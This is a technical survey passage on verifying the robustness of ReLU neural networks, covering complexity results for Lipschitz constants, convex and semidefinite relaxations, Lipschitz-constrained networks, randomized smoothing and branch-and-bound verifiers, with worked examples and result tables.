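W[1]-hardness implies that the exponent must grow with d, but not how fast. If a running time of n^√d were possible, a problem with 25 inputs would take about as long as enumeration now takes with five. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), Froese and colleagues ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than d. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. If true, it implies that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in graphs with n vertices in time f(k) × n^o(k), where o(k) is any function that grows more slowly than k.

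The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm decides 3-SAT in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

times a polynomial. The exponent eventually falls below every fixed multiple of n, which is all that a refutation requires. O'Donnell and Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another one on 28 November.

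Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for formulas with more than 10^10000 variables, so the new algorithms don't help verifiers in practice. But they refute the premise behind the claim that enumeration is essentially optimal. An algorithm with exponent √d may exist, though the refutation does not supply one.

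The W[1]-hardness proofs still hold because the reduction from Clique doesn't use ETH. The refutation of ETH doesn't show that FPT = W[1], but it removes one reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH would have implied. The new algorithm also doesn't refute the weaker assumption behind Barak and colleagues' result on approximating the 2→4 norm. That assumption is only that 3-SAT requires about 2^√n steps, and the new algorithm takes far more.

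In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted other assumptions about exact running times: the standard hypotheses about finding three numbers that sum to zero (3SUM) and computing all shortest paths in a graph (APSP), and one about cliques of total weight zero.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contrasts P ≠ NP with the hypotheses about 3SUM and APSP. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, but no comparable theorem supported those hypotheses. By this standard, FPT ≠ W[1] is better supported than they were, because a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique would give one for every problem in W[1].

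### Convex networks

The reduction from Clique needs negative output weights to make spikes, so it does not apply to convex networks. For convex networks with one hidden layer and no biases, the worst case at 0 is ε times the Lipschitz constant. Verification at 0 is therefore as hard as computing that constant, and the difficulty of both depends on the norm.

For l_1 perturbations, both take polynomial time. For l_infinity perturbations, we can use the formula for the Lipschitz constant as the largest l_1 norm of any point z in the zonotope of the input weights w_i. The l_1 norm of z is the largest value of s·z over all sign vectors s. For a fixed s, the largest s·z is the network's own output at s, so

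L_∞(f) = the maximum over s of Σ max(0, s·w_i)

Computing the constant thus takes 2^d evaluations of the network, one for each corner of the cube, and adding neurons only makes each evaluation longer. Twenty inputs require about a million evaluations, and 784 would require about 10^236. Froese and colleagues extend this approach to convex networks of any depth by solving one linear program per sign vector.

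The l_2 ball has no corners to try, so exact algorithms instead go through the corners of the zonotope, and their number grows with n. One hundred weight vectors in five dimensions can produce about 7.9 million corners. The other part of the COLT problem was whether a fixed-parameter algorithm exists for p strictly between 1 and infinity.

Several groups answered no within a few weeks. An AI pipeline produced a proof for l_2 in July 2026. In August, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) gave another proof for l_2, and Cao, Qi and Wang proved W[1]-hardness for every rational p between 1 and infinity. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* independently proved the same result. Its first drafts also came from language models, which two groups of its authors had prompted separately in May. The authors spent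 the following months repairing gaps in these drafts and extracting the geometric ideas.

*Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) had shown a similar pattern for polytopes described by inequalities. Maximizing the l_1 norm over such a polytope is fixed-parameter tractable, while maximizing the l_p norm is W[1]-hard for every whole number p ≥ 2. This did not settle the question for zonotopes, because describing a zonotope by inequalities can take exponentially more space than listing its generators.

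All the new proofs place points on a circle. In the version with the fewest inputs, each of the k groups of nodes gets two inputs, so d = 2k. Each node corresponds to a pair of opposite points on the circle, and the group's points are the corners of a polygon, so a group with three nodes gets a hexagon. Such a polygon is a zonotope, so neurons with positive output weights can compute the largest dot product between the group's two inputs and any corner. This value never exceeds the l_2 length of the two inputs, and equals it only if they point exactly towards a corner. The worst perturbation of length 1 therefore selects one node per group.

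A second, much weaker set of neurons adds a small bonus for each pair of selected nodes connected by an edge. The maximum reaches a threshold only if the selected nodes form a clique. Hendrickx and Olshevsky's proof for matrix norms has the same structure.

To get from l_2 to other norms, *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* replaces each coordinate t of a zonotope's points with two coordinates, 1 + t and 1 − t, after scaling t to be very small. Then

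|1 + t|^p + |1 − t|^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)t²

so the point with the largest l_p norm is also the one with the largest l_2 norm. At p = 1 the factor p(p − 1) is zero and the argument fails. This is the case that the 2^d sign vectors solve, since l_1 lengths in the zonotope correspond to l_infinity perturbations of the input.

| Perturbation norm | Convex network, one hidden layer | General network, one hidden layer |
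|---|---|---|
| l_1 | polynomial time | W[1]-hard |
| l_p, rational p between 1 and infinity | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| l_infinity | 2^d evaluations | W[1]-hard |

### Trading accuracy for speed

In low dimensions, we can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a convex network well. For l_2, we choose a finite set of directions such that every vector is within an angle θ of one of them. For each direction, one pass over the weights finds the farthest point of the zonotope in that direction. If z is the longest vector in the zonotope, some chosen direction is within θ of z, so the point found for that direction has length at least |z| cos θ. With θ = 8 degrees, the length of the longest vector found is within 1% of the Lipschitz constant.

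The number of directions grows like (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) for a relative error of ε and does not depend on the number of neurons. The deterministic algorithm of Cao, Qi and Wang has the same dependence on ε.

An earlier method by Shenmaier uses random sampling and works for every norm. Its running time is (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial. For d = 5 and a 10% error (ε = 0.1), the first factor is about 4 million, whether the network has 100 neurons or 10,000. Exact enumeration may have to check up to 8 × 10^14 corners for 10,000 neurons. Lowering the sampling method's error to 1% raises the first factor to about 3 × 10^11.

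Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm can approximate the l_2 Lipschitz constant to within a relative error ε in time g(d) times a polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Under the same condition, even if g(d) grows exponentially, the remaining factor in the running time cannot be a fixed polynomial in the input size and 1/ε.

The proof works because the gap between yes and no cases shrinks only polynomially as the graph grows. In the construction, a wrong choice in a polygon with m candidates lowers the squared length by at least a fraction 1/(6(m² + 1)²), which is about 1 in 61,000 for m = 10. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε could set ε below the gap and solve a W[1]-hard problem exactly. If the gap were exponentially small, 1/ε would be exponentially large and the argument would fail.

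### Narrow networks applied repeatedly

Exact verification remains hard even if the number of neurons per layer is also restricted. Bournez and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and only four neurons per layer. A layer of four neurons cuts each region into at most 16 pieces, but ten such layers can produce up to 16^10, or about 10^12.

They also study what happens when a program feeds the output of such a network back in as its next input, as when a controller acts at every time step. The question is whether some starting point in a given box reaches a target box within T steps. Its difficulty depends on how the problem states T:

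- If the input spells out T in unary, as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is in binary, so that 20 digits can stand for a million steps, it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for such a problem, whether or not P = NP.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm always gives the right answer.

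The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the four numbers store the machine's tape and its current state, the third is working space, and the fourth detects invalid inputs. In binary, the tapes 0111… and 1000… would be the same number, and reading the first digit would require a jump that a continuous network cannot make. The construction instead writes the tape in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. Numbers that start with 1 then lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can tell them apart with

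max(0, 3x − 1.5) − max(0, 3x − 2.5)

which is 0 in the first range and 1 in the second.

A verifier also covers starting points that don't encode any tape, just as it covered inputs between 0 and 1 in the first reduction from 3-SAT. The fourth number rises above zero as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it never falls again. The target box requires this number to be zero, so a starting point can't count as a success once its simulation has read an invalid digit.

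## What can fast sound bounds guarantee?

Fast sound bounds can overestimate the worst case, but they still prove a network safe when its margin exceeds the bound. For the triangle network with ε = 0.1, the true worst case is 0.4 and the bounds range from 0.45 to 1.2. Only the semidefinite bounds have a guaranteed approximation factor, and in general that factor applies to an estimate of the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer, not to the worst case itself. Another option is to design the network, or the way it makes predictions, so that a useful bound is available from the start.

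| Bound | Value for the triangle network | Safe margins that it fails to certify |
|---|---|---|
| intervals, or the product of layer norms | 1.2 | from 0.4 to just below 1.2 |
| linear relaxation of each neuron | 0.6 | from 0.4 to just below 0.6 |
| semidefinite relaxation of the network | 0.52 | from 0.4 to just below 0.52 |
| semidefinite relaxation of Max-Cut | 0.45 | from 0.4 to just below 0.45 |

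The earlier classifier with margin 0.5 is robust, but only the last bound proves it.

### Intervals and layer norms

Interval bounds replace every number in the network with a range. In the triangle network each input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so each difference x_i − x_j lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and each ReLU neuron outputs something between 0 and 0.2. The output is the sum of six neurons, so it is at most

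6 × 0.2 = 1.2

Computing this bound takes little more work than running the network. The bound is loose because the six neurons cannot all reach 0.2 together. The neurons for x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1 are never on at the same time, which accounts for a factor of 2. The rest of the gap arises because no cut contains all three edges.

The product of layer norms gives the same number by another route. If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 6, the two together stretch them by at most 12. In l_infinity, the first layer's factor is the largest l_1 norm of any row, which is |1| + |−1| = 2. ReLU never increases distances. The output layer has six weights of 1, so its factor is 6. The output therefore changes by at most

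2 × 6 × 0.1 = 1.2

Interval bounds and the product of the layer norms can disagree. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example max(0, −1000 × max(0, 1000x)). The inner neuron's output is never negative, so the outer neuron's output is always 0. Interval bounds show this, but the product of the layer norms gives a Lipschitz bound of a million.

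### A linear relaxation of each neuron

Intervals discard the connection between a neuron's input and its output. A linear relaxation keeps part of it. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The output max(0, z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three inequalities enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the neuron's graph. In the triangle network l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper line is z/2 + 0.1. The two neurons for an edge have inputs z and −z, and their sum is at most

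(z/2 + 0.1) + (−z/2 + 0.1) = 0.2

Three edges give 0.6. The relaxation reaches this value at x = 0, where it allows all six neurons to output 0.1 although their true output is 0.

With all three inequalities per neuron, finding the best bound is a linear program. The widely used methods DeepPoly and CROWN keep only one of the two lower lines, so they can compute a bound without a solver by substituting the lines into each other from the output back to the input. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods as mathematically identical. The choice of lower line can change the bound. In the toy network max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, the first neuron always equals x + 1. Using 0 as the lower line for the second neuron gives a bound of 2, while using x gives the true maximum of 1. The triangle network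 has only positive output weights, so the bound on its maximum depends only on the upper lines, and all these methods return 0.6.

If no neuron can switch within the ball, the linear bound is exact. For example, it gives the true worst case of 2.4 for the triangle network around the input (1, 0.5, 0), whereas interval bounds give 0.7 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 2.6.

When every neuron can switch, the bound may be far off. For the norm network ‖Ax‖_1 around 0, the linear relaxation always returns ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. This would be the true maximum if a single x could give all the terms in each row of Ax the same sign. For a graph network, it is the value we would get if some cut contained every edge. That is at most a factor of 2 too high, because every graph has a cut with at least half its edges.

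For other matrices, the linear bound's error has no such limit. The tensor product of ten copies of the earlier matrix H, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), has 1,024 rows and columns. Its entries are all 1 or −1, so the linear bound, which is the sum of their absolute values, is 1,024². Its rows are perpendicular, so the ∞→1 norm is at most 1,024^1.5. The linear bound is therefore at least 32 times the norm, and this factor keeps growing with the size of the matrix. The semidefinite relaxation stays within a factor of 1.78 of the norm for every matrix.

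### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) examined how much the linear methods could improve. They put existing methods into a common framework, in which a verifier replaces each activation function separately with a convex set. For ReLU, the tightest such set is the triangle. They also proved that methods that solve the dual problem, by optimizing multipliers on the constraints, have the same optimum. So no method in the framework can be tighter than the full linear program that uses the triangle for each neuron.

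To measure this limit, they solved that program exactly for small image classifiers. This requires separate linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, and the experiments used more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each percentage is a bound on the share of test images that the network gets wrong, either unaltered or after an l_infinity perturbation. The exact solver was limited to an hour per problem, so it sometimes returned only a range.

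| Training | Radius | Errors an attack found | Exact solver | Best linear relaxation | Faster linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| to make the linear bound small | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the exact solver proved that at most 34.4% of the images are vulnerable, so the bound from the best linear relaxation is at least 27 percentage points too high. Solving that relaxation fully instead of using the faster method lowers the bound by only about 10 points.

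Salman and colleagues also estimated the smallest successful perturbation for ten images per dataset. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the linear methods certified a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The attack may miss smaller perturbations, which could explain part of the gap, but the exact results in the table show that the relaxation causes much of the problem.

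The last row of the table differs because training penalized the linear bound itself. The network adapted, and the best relaxation comes within 3 points of the true value. The barrier therefore limits linear methods much less on networks trained for them than on other networks. Tighter bounds are not always better training targets, though. Baader and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best certified-training methods all used intervals, the loosest relaxation, because tighter ones are harder to optimize. These methods reduced ordinary accuracy.

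### Considering several neurons together

One way past the barrier is to relax a group of neurons jointly. For example, a network can compute max(x, y) as y + max(0, x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum output is 1. The triangle relaxation of the single neuron gives max(0, x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so it bounds the output by (x + y + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5. Relaxing the neuron jointly with y adds the inequality max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which bounds the output by exactly 1.

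Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs, so rewriting the network cannot make single-neuron methods exact for this function. Joint relaxations do not have this limitation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that any function a ReLU network computes can also be computed by a network for which the best joint relaxation of each layer is exact. Their proof builds that network from the exact bounds, so it does not provide a way to find them.

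For a fixed network, however, joint relaxation has a barrier of its own. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the first layer sends a square of inputs to the set U in the plane. U consists of a small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

|u_1 − 1| + |u_2 − 1|

This is at least 1 everywhere on U. But the point (1, 1) lies halfway between the tips of the two spikes, so every convex set containing U also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0. Even a perfect relaxation of each layer therefore returns a minimum of 0 instead of 1, and scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

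Relaxing several layers at once removes the error in this example, but not in general. Mao and colleagues prove that the error returns if the relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers smaller than the whole. One can separate the two halves of the network with layers that only copy their input, adding enough of them that no jointly relaxed block contains both halves.

The triangle network has only one hidden layer, so a joint relaxation of all six neurons would give exactly 0.4. Smaller groups may not tighten the bound at all. If each group covers the neurons of only two edges, the bound remains 0.6, because a cut can contain any two edges of the triangle but not all three. For large graphs, computing the perfect joint relaxation is NP-hard because it would give the maximum cut. Practical joint methods therefore use small groups and leave some error, or they split the problem into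 cases, as complete verifiers do.

### Semidefinite bounds and the ∞→1 norm

Semidefinite relaxations fall outside the framework of Salman and colleagues because they also track products of pairs of variables. A ReLU neuron's output y is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0

In 2018 Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang wrote the verification of ReLU networks as a problem with quadratic constraints and relaxed it to a semidefinite program. In the triangle network, the relaxation replaces the inputs with vectors of length at most 0.1, and each edge contributes the distance between the vectors at its two ends. The total is largest when the vectors are 120 degrees apart, as in Grothendieck's relaxation of the matrix B, so the bound is 3√3 × 0.1, or about 0.52. The Max-Cut relaxation lowers the bound to 2 × 2.25 × 0.1 = 0.45, but a verifier would have to detect that the network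 encodes a graph to use it.

The same three authors published another certificate in 2018, for networks with one hidden layer, and here the ∞→1 norm appears directly. The certificate bounds what *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* calls the formal Lipschitz constant. Let the network be

f(x) = Σ u_i max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

and let a_i = u_i w_i be the contribution of neuron i to the slope when it is on. The formal constant allows every neuron to be on or off independently, whether or not any input produces that pattern. For l_infinity perturbations it is the largest l_1 norm of Σ t_i a_i over all t_i in {0, 1}.

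The extra-row construction for convex networks works here too, with columns in place of rows. The formal constant is half the ∞→1 norm of the matrix whose columns are the vectors a_i and their sum. In the triangle network the a_i cancel in pairs, so their sum is zero. The norm of the matrix is 8, so the formal constant is 4. The semidefinite program returns 5.20, which again gives a bound of 0.52 on the worst case.

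Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang presented their semidefinite program as a heuristic. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* showed that it is essentially Grothendieck's relaxation, so the upper bound it computes is at most K_G (about 1.78) times the formal constant. For a given margin, the certified radius is therefore at least 56% of the radius that the exact constant would certify. For l_2 perturbations, the formal constant leads to an ∞→2 norm instead, and the factor falls to √(π/2), or about 1.25.

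The formal constant can be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its true constant is 1. Its formal constant is 2, because the definition allows both neurons to be on at once. For convex networks with one hidden layer, the two constants are equal when the input is measured in the l_infinity norm.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant may bound the worst case only loosely, because it covers decreases in the output as well as increases. For example, the output of the three-node network with output weights 2, −3 and −3 never rises above 0. When x_1 > x_2 > x_3, its slope is (−1, −5, 6), so its l_infinity constant is 12. A certificate based on that constant has to allow for an output of 1.2 at ε = 0.1, although the true maximum is 0. No refinement of the semidefinite program could extend its guarantee to the worst case of all networks with one hidden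 layer, because approximating that worst case within any factor is NP-hard.

### Lipschitz bounds for deeper networks

With more than one hidden layer, the slope is a product of several layers' on/off choices, and Grothendieck's inequality no longer applies directly. Semidefinite methods for deeper networks instead use the fact that ReLU is increasing and has slope at most 1. If a neuron's input changes from v to v′ and its output from y to y′, then

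(y′ − y)(y′ − y − (v′ − v)) ≤ 0

This means that the output moves in the same direction as the input or not at all, and never farther than the input does. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a weighted combination of these inequalities, one per neuron, to prove an l_2 Lipschitz bound for the whole network. It searches for all the weights at once in a single large semidefinite program. ECLipsE, a 2024 method by Xu and Sivaranjani, breaks the large constraint into a sequence of smaller ones, one layer at a time.

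The function max(0, 3x) − max(0, 2x) shows what the inequality adds. If we know only that each neuron's slope has size at most 1, the best bound is 3 + 2 = 5, because the two terms could reinforce each other. If we also know that the slopes are never negative, the bound falls to 3. The function equals max(0, x), so the true constant is 1, but finding this requires knowing that both neurons switch at the same point.

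Kuang and colleagues compared such bounds with the product of layer norms on a three-layer MNIST network of width 100. They also tried to improve the product with a simple rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number can change the norms of the two layers, but it leaves the network's function unchanged. For instance, 10 × max(0, 0.1x_1) + max(0, x_2) has an l_2 product of about 10.05, while the same function written as max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2) has a product of √2, which is exact. They used a standard optimizer to choose the factor for each neuron.

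| Method | Bound on the l_2 Lipschitz constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| product of layer norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Rescaling achieves 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. For the same margin, ECLipsE certifies a radius 50% larger than the plain product does. These figures come from one small network whose true Lipschitz constant is unknown, so we can use them to rank the methods but not to tell how loose the best bound is. In other studies they cite, the plain product overestimated the constant by factors ranging from a hundred to more than 10^20.

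All three bounds ignore the biases. In the toy network max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), changing the bias from 1 to 0 makes the two neurons cancel, and the true constant drops from 1 to 0. A method that ignores the biases must return at least 1 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues prove that this kind of error can grow in proportion to a layer's width and compound over several layers.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

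Instead of estimating the constant after training, one can fix it in advance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on networks in which every layer has an l_2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product of the layer constants is then also at most 1, so the bound is known without any computation. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than

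m/√2

changes the class. The √2 appears because moving the vector of logits by a distance r can change the difference between two of them by at most √2 r. A lead of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.35, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve every l_2 length. There are three main ways to obtain them:

- Training can add a penalty for matrices that are not orthogonal. This gets close but does not guarantee a constant of 1.
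- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, any number can serve as the angle of a rotation.
- The optimizer can start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each step.

These layers avoid much of the looseness of the product bound, since a matrix that preserves all lengths stretches every direction equally. But the network must still learn large margins. Multiplying an ordinary network's logits by ten also multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. With the constant fixed at 1, training can increase the certified radius only by moving the class boundary away from the data, and the loss function usually rewards this explicitly.

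The standard measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. The measure includes correctness because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, as Brau and colleagues stress, and a network can be wrong throughout the certified ball.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method in *LipNeXt* to scale this approach to about 2 billion parameters. They replaced ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, so its slope is always 1 or −1. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their largest model has an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 68.6% at an l_2 radius of 0.28. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the certified accuracy is 41.2% at radius 0.14. A second model, trained for radius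 1, certifies 22.4%.

Model size helped less at radius 0.14 than at radius 1. An earlier model with 86 million parameters had already certified 40.7% of ImageNet at radius 0.14. Its training included artificially generated images, which Hu and colleagues did not use on ImageNet. At radius 1, the previous Lipschitz model in their comparison certified 14.2%.

The method also restricts the choice of architecture. The attention layers of standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input together. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

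### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it doesn't use the weights. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new, more stable classifier, and the guarantee applies only to it, not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that, if p is above 1/2, no l_2 perturbation shorter than

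σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal random number falls with probability p. This too is a Lipschitz bound. Shifting the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, and the winning class keeps its majority as long as the result is positive. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a statistical lower bound estimated from samples. Common choices are 10,000 samples and at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius for a given input. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. A larger σ raises the cap but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

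Two recent methods reduce this loss of accuracy. Both first pass the noisy image through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each input. A perturbation might alter that choice, so the method smooths the choice as well and certifies the smaller of the two radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoised image as misleading as possible.

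| ImageNet method | Guarantee | Certified at l_2 radius 0.5 | At radius 1 | At radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | deterministic | not reported | 22.4% | not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | 99.9% confidence per input | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% confidence per input | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The last row uses only 100 test images, so each of its figures could be off by around 9 points. Even so, smoothing certifies at least twice as many ImageNet images at radius 1 as the Lipschitz-constrained network does. The methods are much closer on CIFAR-10, where Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6% at radius 0.25 and Hu and colleagues certify 68.6% at radius 0.28.

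The methods differ far more in computing time. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' method took about 23 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and standard smoothing took about 14. The Lipschitz-constrained network needs one forward pass.

All these accuracies are for l_2 perturbations, and they do not translate well to l_infinity. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Changing each of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives a perturbation of l_2 length 1.5. An l_2 certificate for such an image would need a radius of about 12 to cover an l_infinity radius of eight steps, a common setting for CIFAR-10.

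## How far do complete verifiers get within a compute budget?

Complete verifiers now solve most of the benchmark instances used to compare them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool solved 93.8% of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes per instance, depending on the benchmark. Most of the failures involved image classifiers. However, success rates depend heavily on how researchers choose the instances. Also, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the floating-point program that runs the network.

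### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU network in this form, a verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron's input z. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases the neuron is linear, so it needs no whole-number variable.

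A neuron with l < 0 < u is undecided, and it gets a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. The rest of the network is linear, so the solver can find the network's exact maximum.

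If we let each a take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) notes. Eliminating a from the conditions gives the linear relaxation of each neuron, so for the triangle network with ε = 0.1 the maximum is again 0.6, with all six binary variables at 1/2. Requiring each a to be 0 or 1 lowers the maximum to the true value, 0.4.

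### Branch and bound on the triangle network

Solvers find whole-number solutions by branch and bound, which divides a problem into parts and discards the parts that cannot matter. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of this approach. A verifier starts with the whole perturbation ball as its only part and repeats these steps:

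1. Compute a sound upper bound on the output in the part. If the bound does not exceed the threshold, the part is safe.
2. Otherwise, look for a perturbation that pushes the output above the threshold. If one turns up, stop and return it as a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the part, choose an undecided neuron and split the part in two, with the neuron on in one half and off in the other.

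The network is robust if every part is safe. The procedure eventually ends because the network is linear on any part without undecided neurons, so the bound there is exact.

The triangle classifier with margin 0.5 is robust, but the linear relaxation cannot prove it. The first split is on the neuron for x_1 − x_2. In the half where x_1 ≥ x_2, the split fixes this neuron as on and the one for x_2 − x_1 as off. The edge then contributes exactly x_1 − x_2, which can reach 0.2. The relaxation still allows 0.2 for each of the other two edges, so the bound is still 0.6.

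| Part of the ball | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| everything | 0.6 |
| x_1 ≥ x_2 | 0.6 |
| x_1 ≥ x_2 and x_1 ≥ x_3 | 0.6 |
| x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ x_3 | 0.4 |
| x_1 ≥ x_3 ≥ x_2 | 0.4 |
| x_3 ≥ x_1 ≥ x_2 | 0.4 |

The last part needs only two splits, because the first two edges there contribute (x_1 − x_2) + (x_3 − x_1) = x_3 − x_2, which is at most 0.2, and the third adds at most 0.2. The half with x_2 ≥ x_1 works the same way with nodes 1 and 2 swapped. In total, the verifier makes five splits and ends with six parts, one for each ordering of the inputs.

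At least one part has a bound of 0.6 until the fifth split, so a verifier that runs out of time after four splits has no better guarantee than it had at the start.

Only margins from 0.4 to just below 0.6 require a search. For larger margins, the first bound is enough to verify the property, and for smaller ones, an attack finds a counterexample without any splits.

### How the tree grows

In the worst case, each additional undecided neuron doubles the number of parts. If a graphics processor can bound 100,000 parts per second, it can work through the full tree for 22 undecided neurons in 100 seconds. Increasing the budget to 1,000 seconds raises that to only 25 neurons.

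The graph networks show how wasteful splitting on neurons can be. When a graph has ten nodes and an edge between every pair, its network has 90 neurons, and splitting on them can divide the input space into 3.6 million regions, one for each ordering of the inputs. Because the network is convex, checking the graph's 512 cuts would be enough, but a general verifier that splits on neurons does not use the convexity.

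Verifiers can handle larger networks because they usually settle a part of the problem long before they have fixed every neuron as on or off. Earlier splits often fix the states of later neurons too. For example, if x_3 ≥ x_1 and x_1 ≥ x_2, the neuron for x_3 − x_2 must be on. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how bounds reveal both these implied states and combinations of states that cannot occur together.

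The order of the splits also matters, because splitting on a neuron that hardly affects the output doubles the number of parts and barely improves their bounds. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the next neuron. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead, which works well for networks with few inputs. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), splitting on neurons is far more efficient for networks with many inputs.

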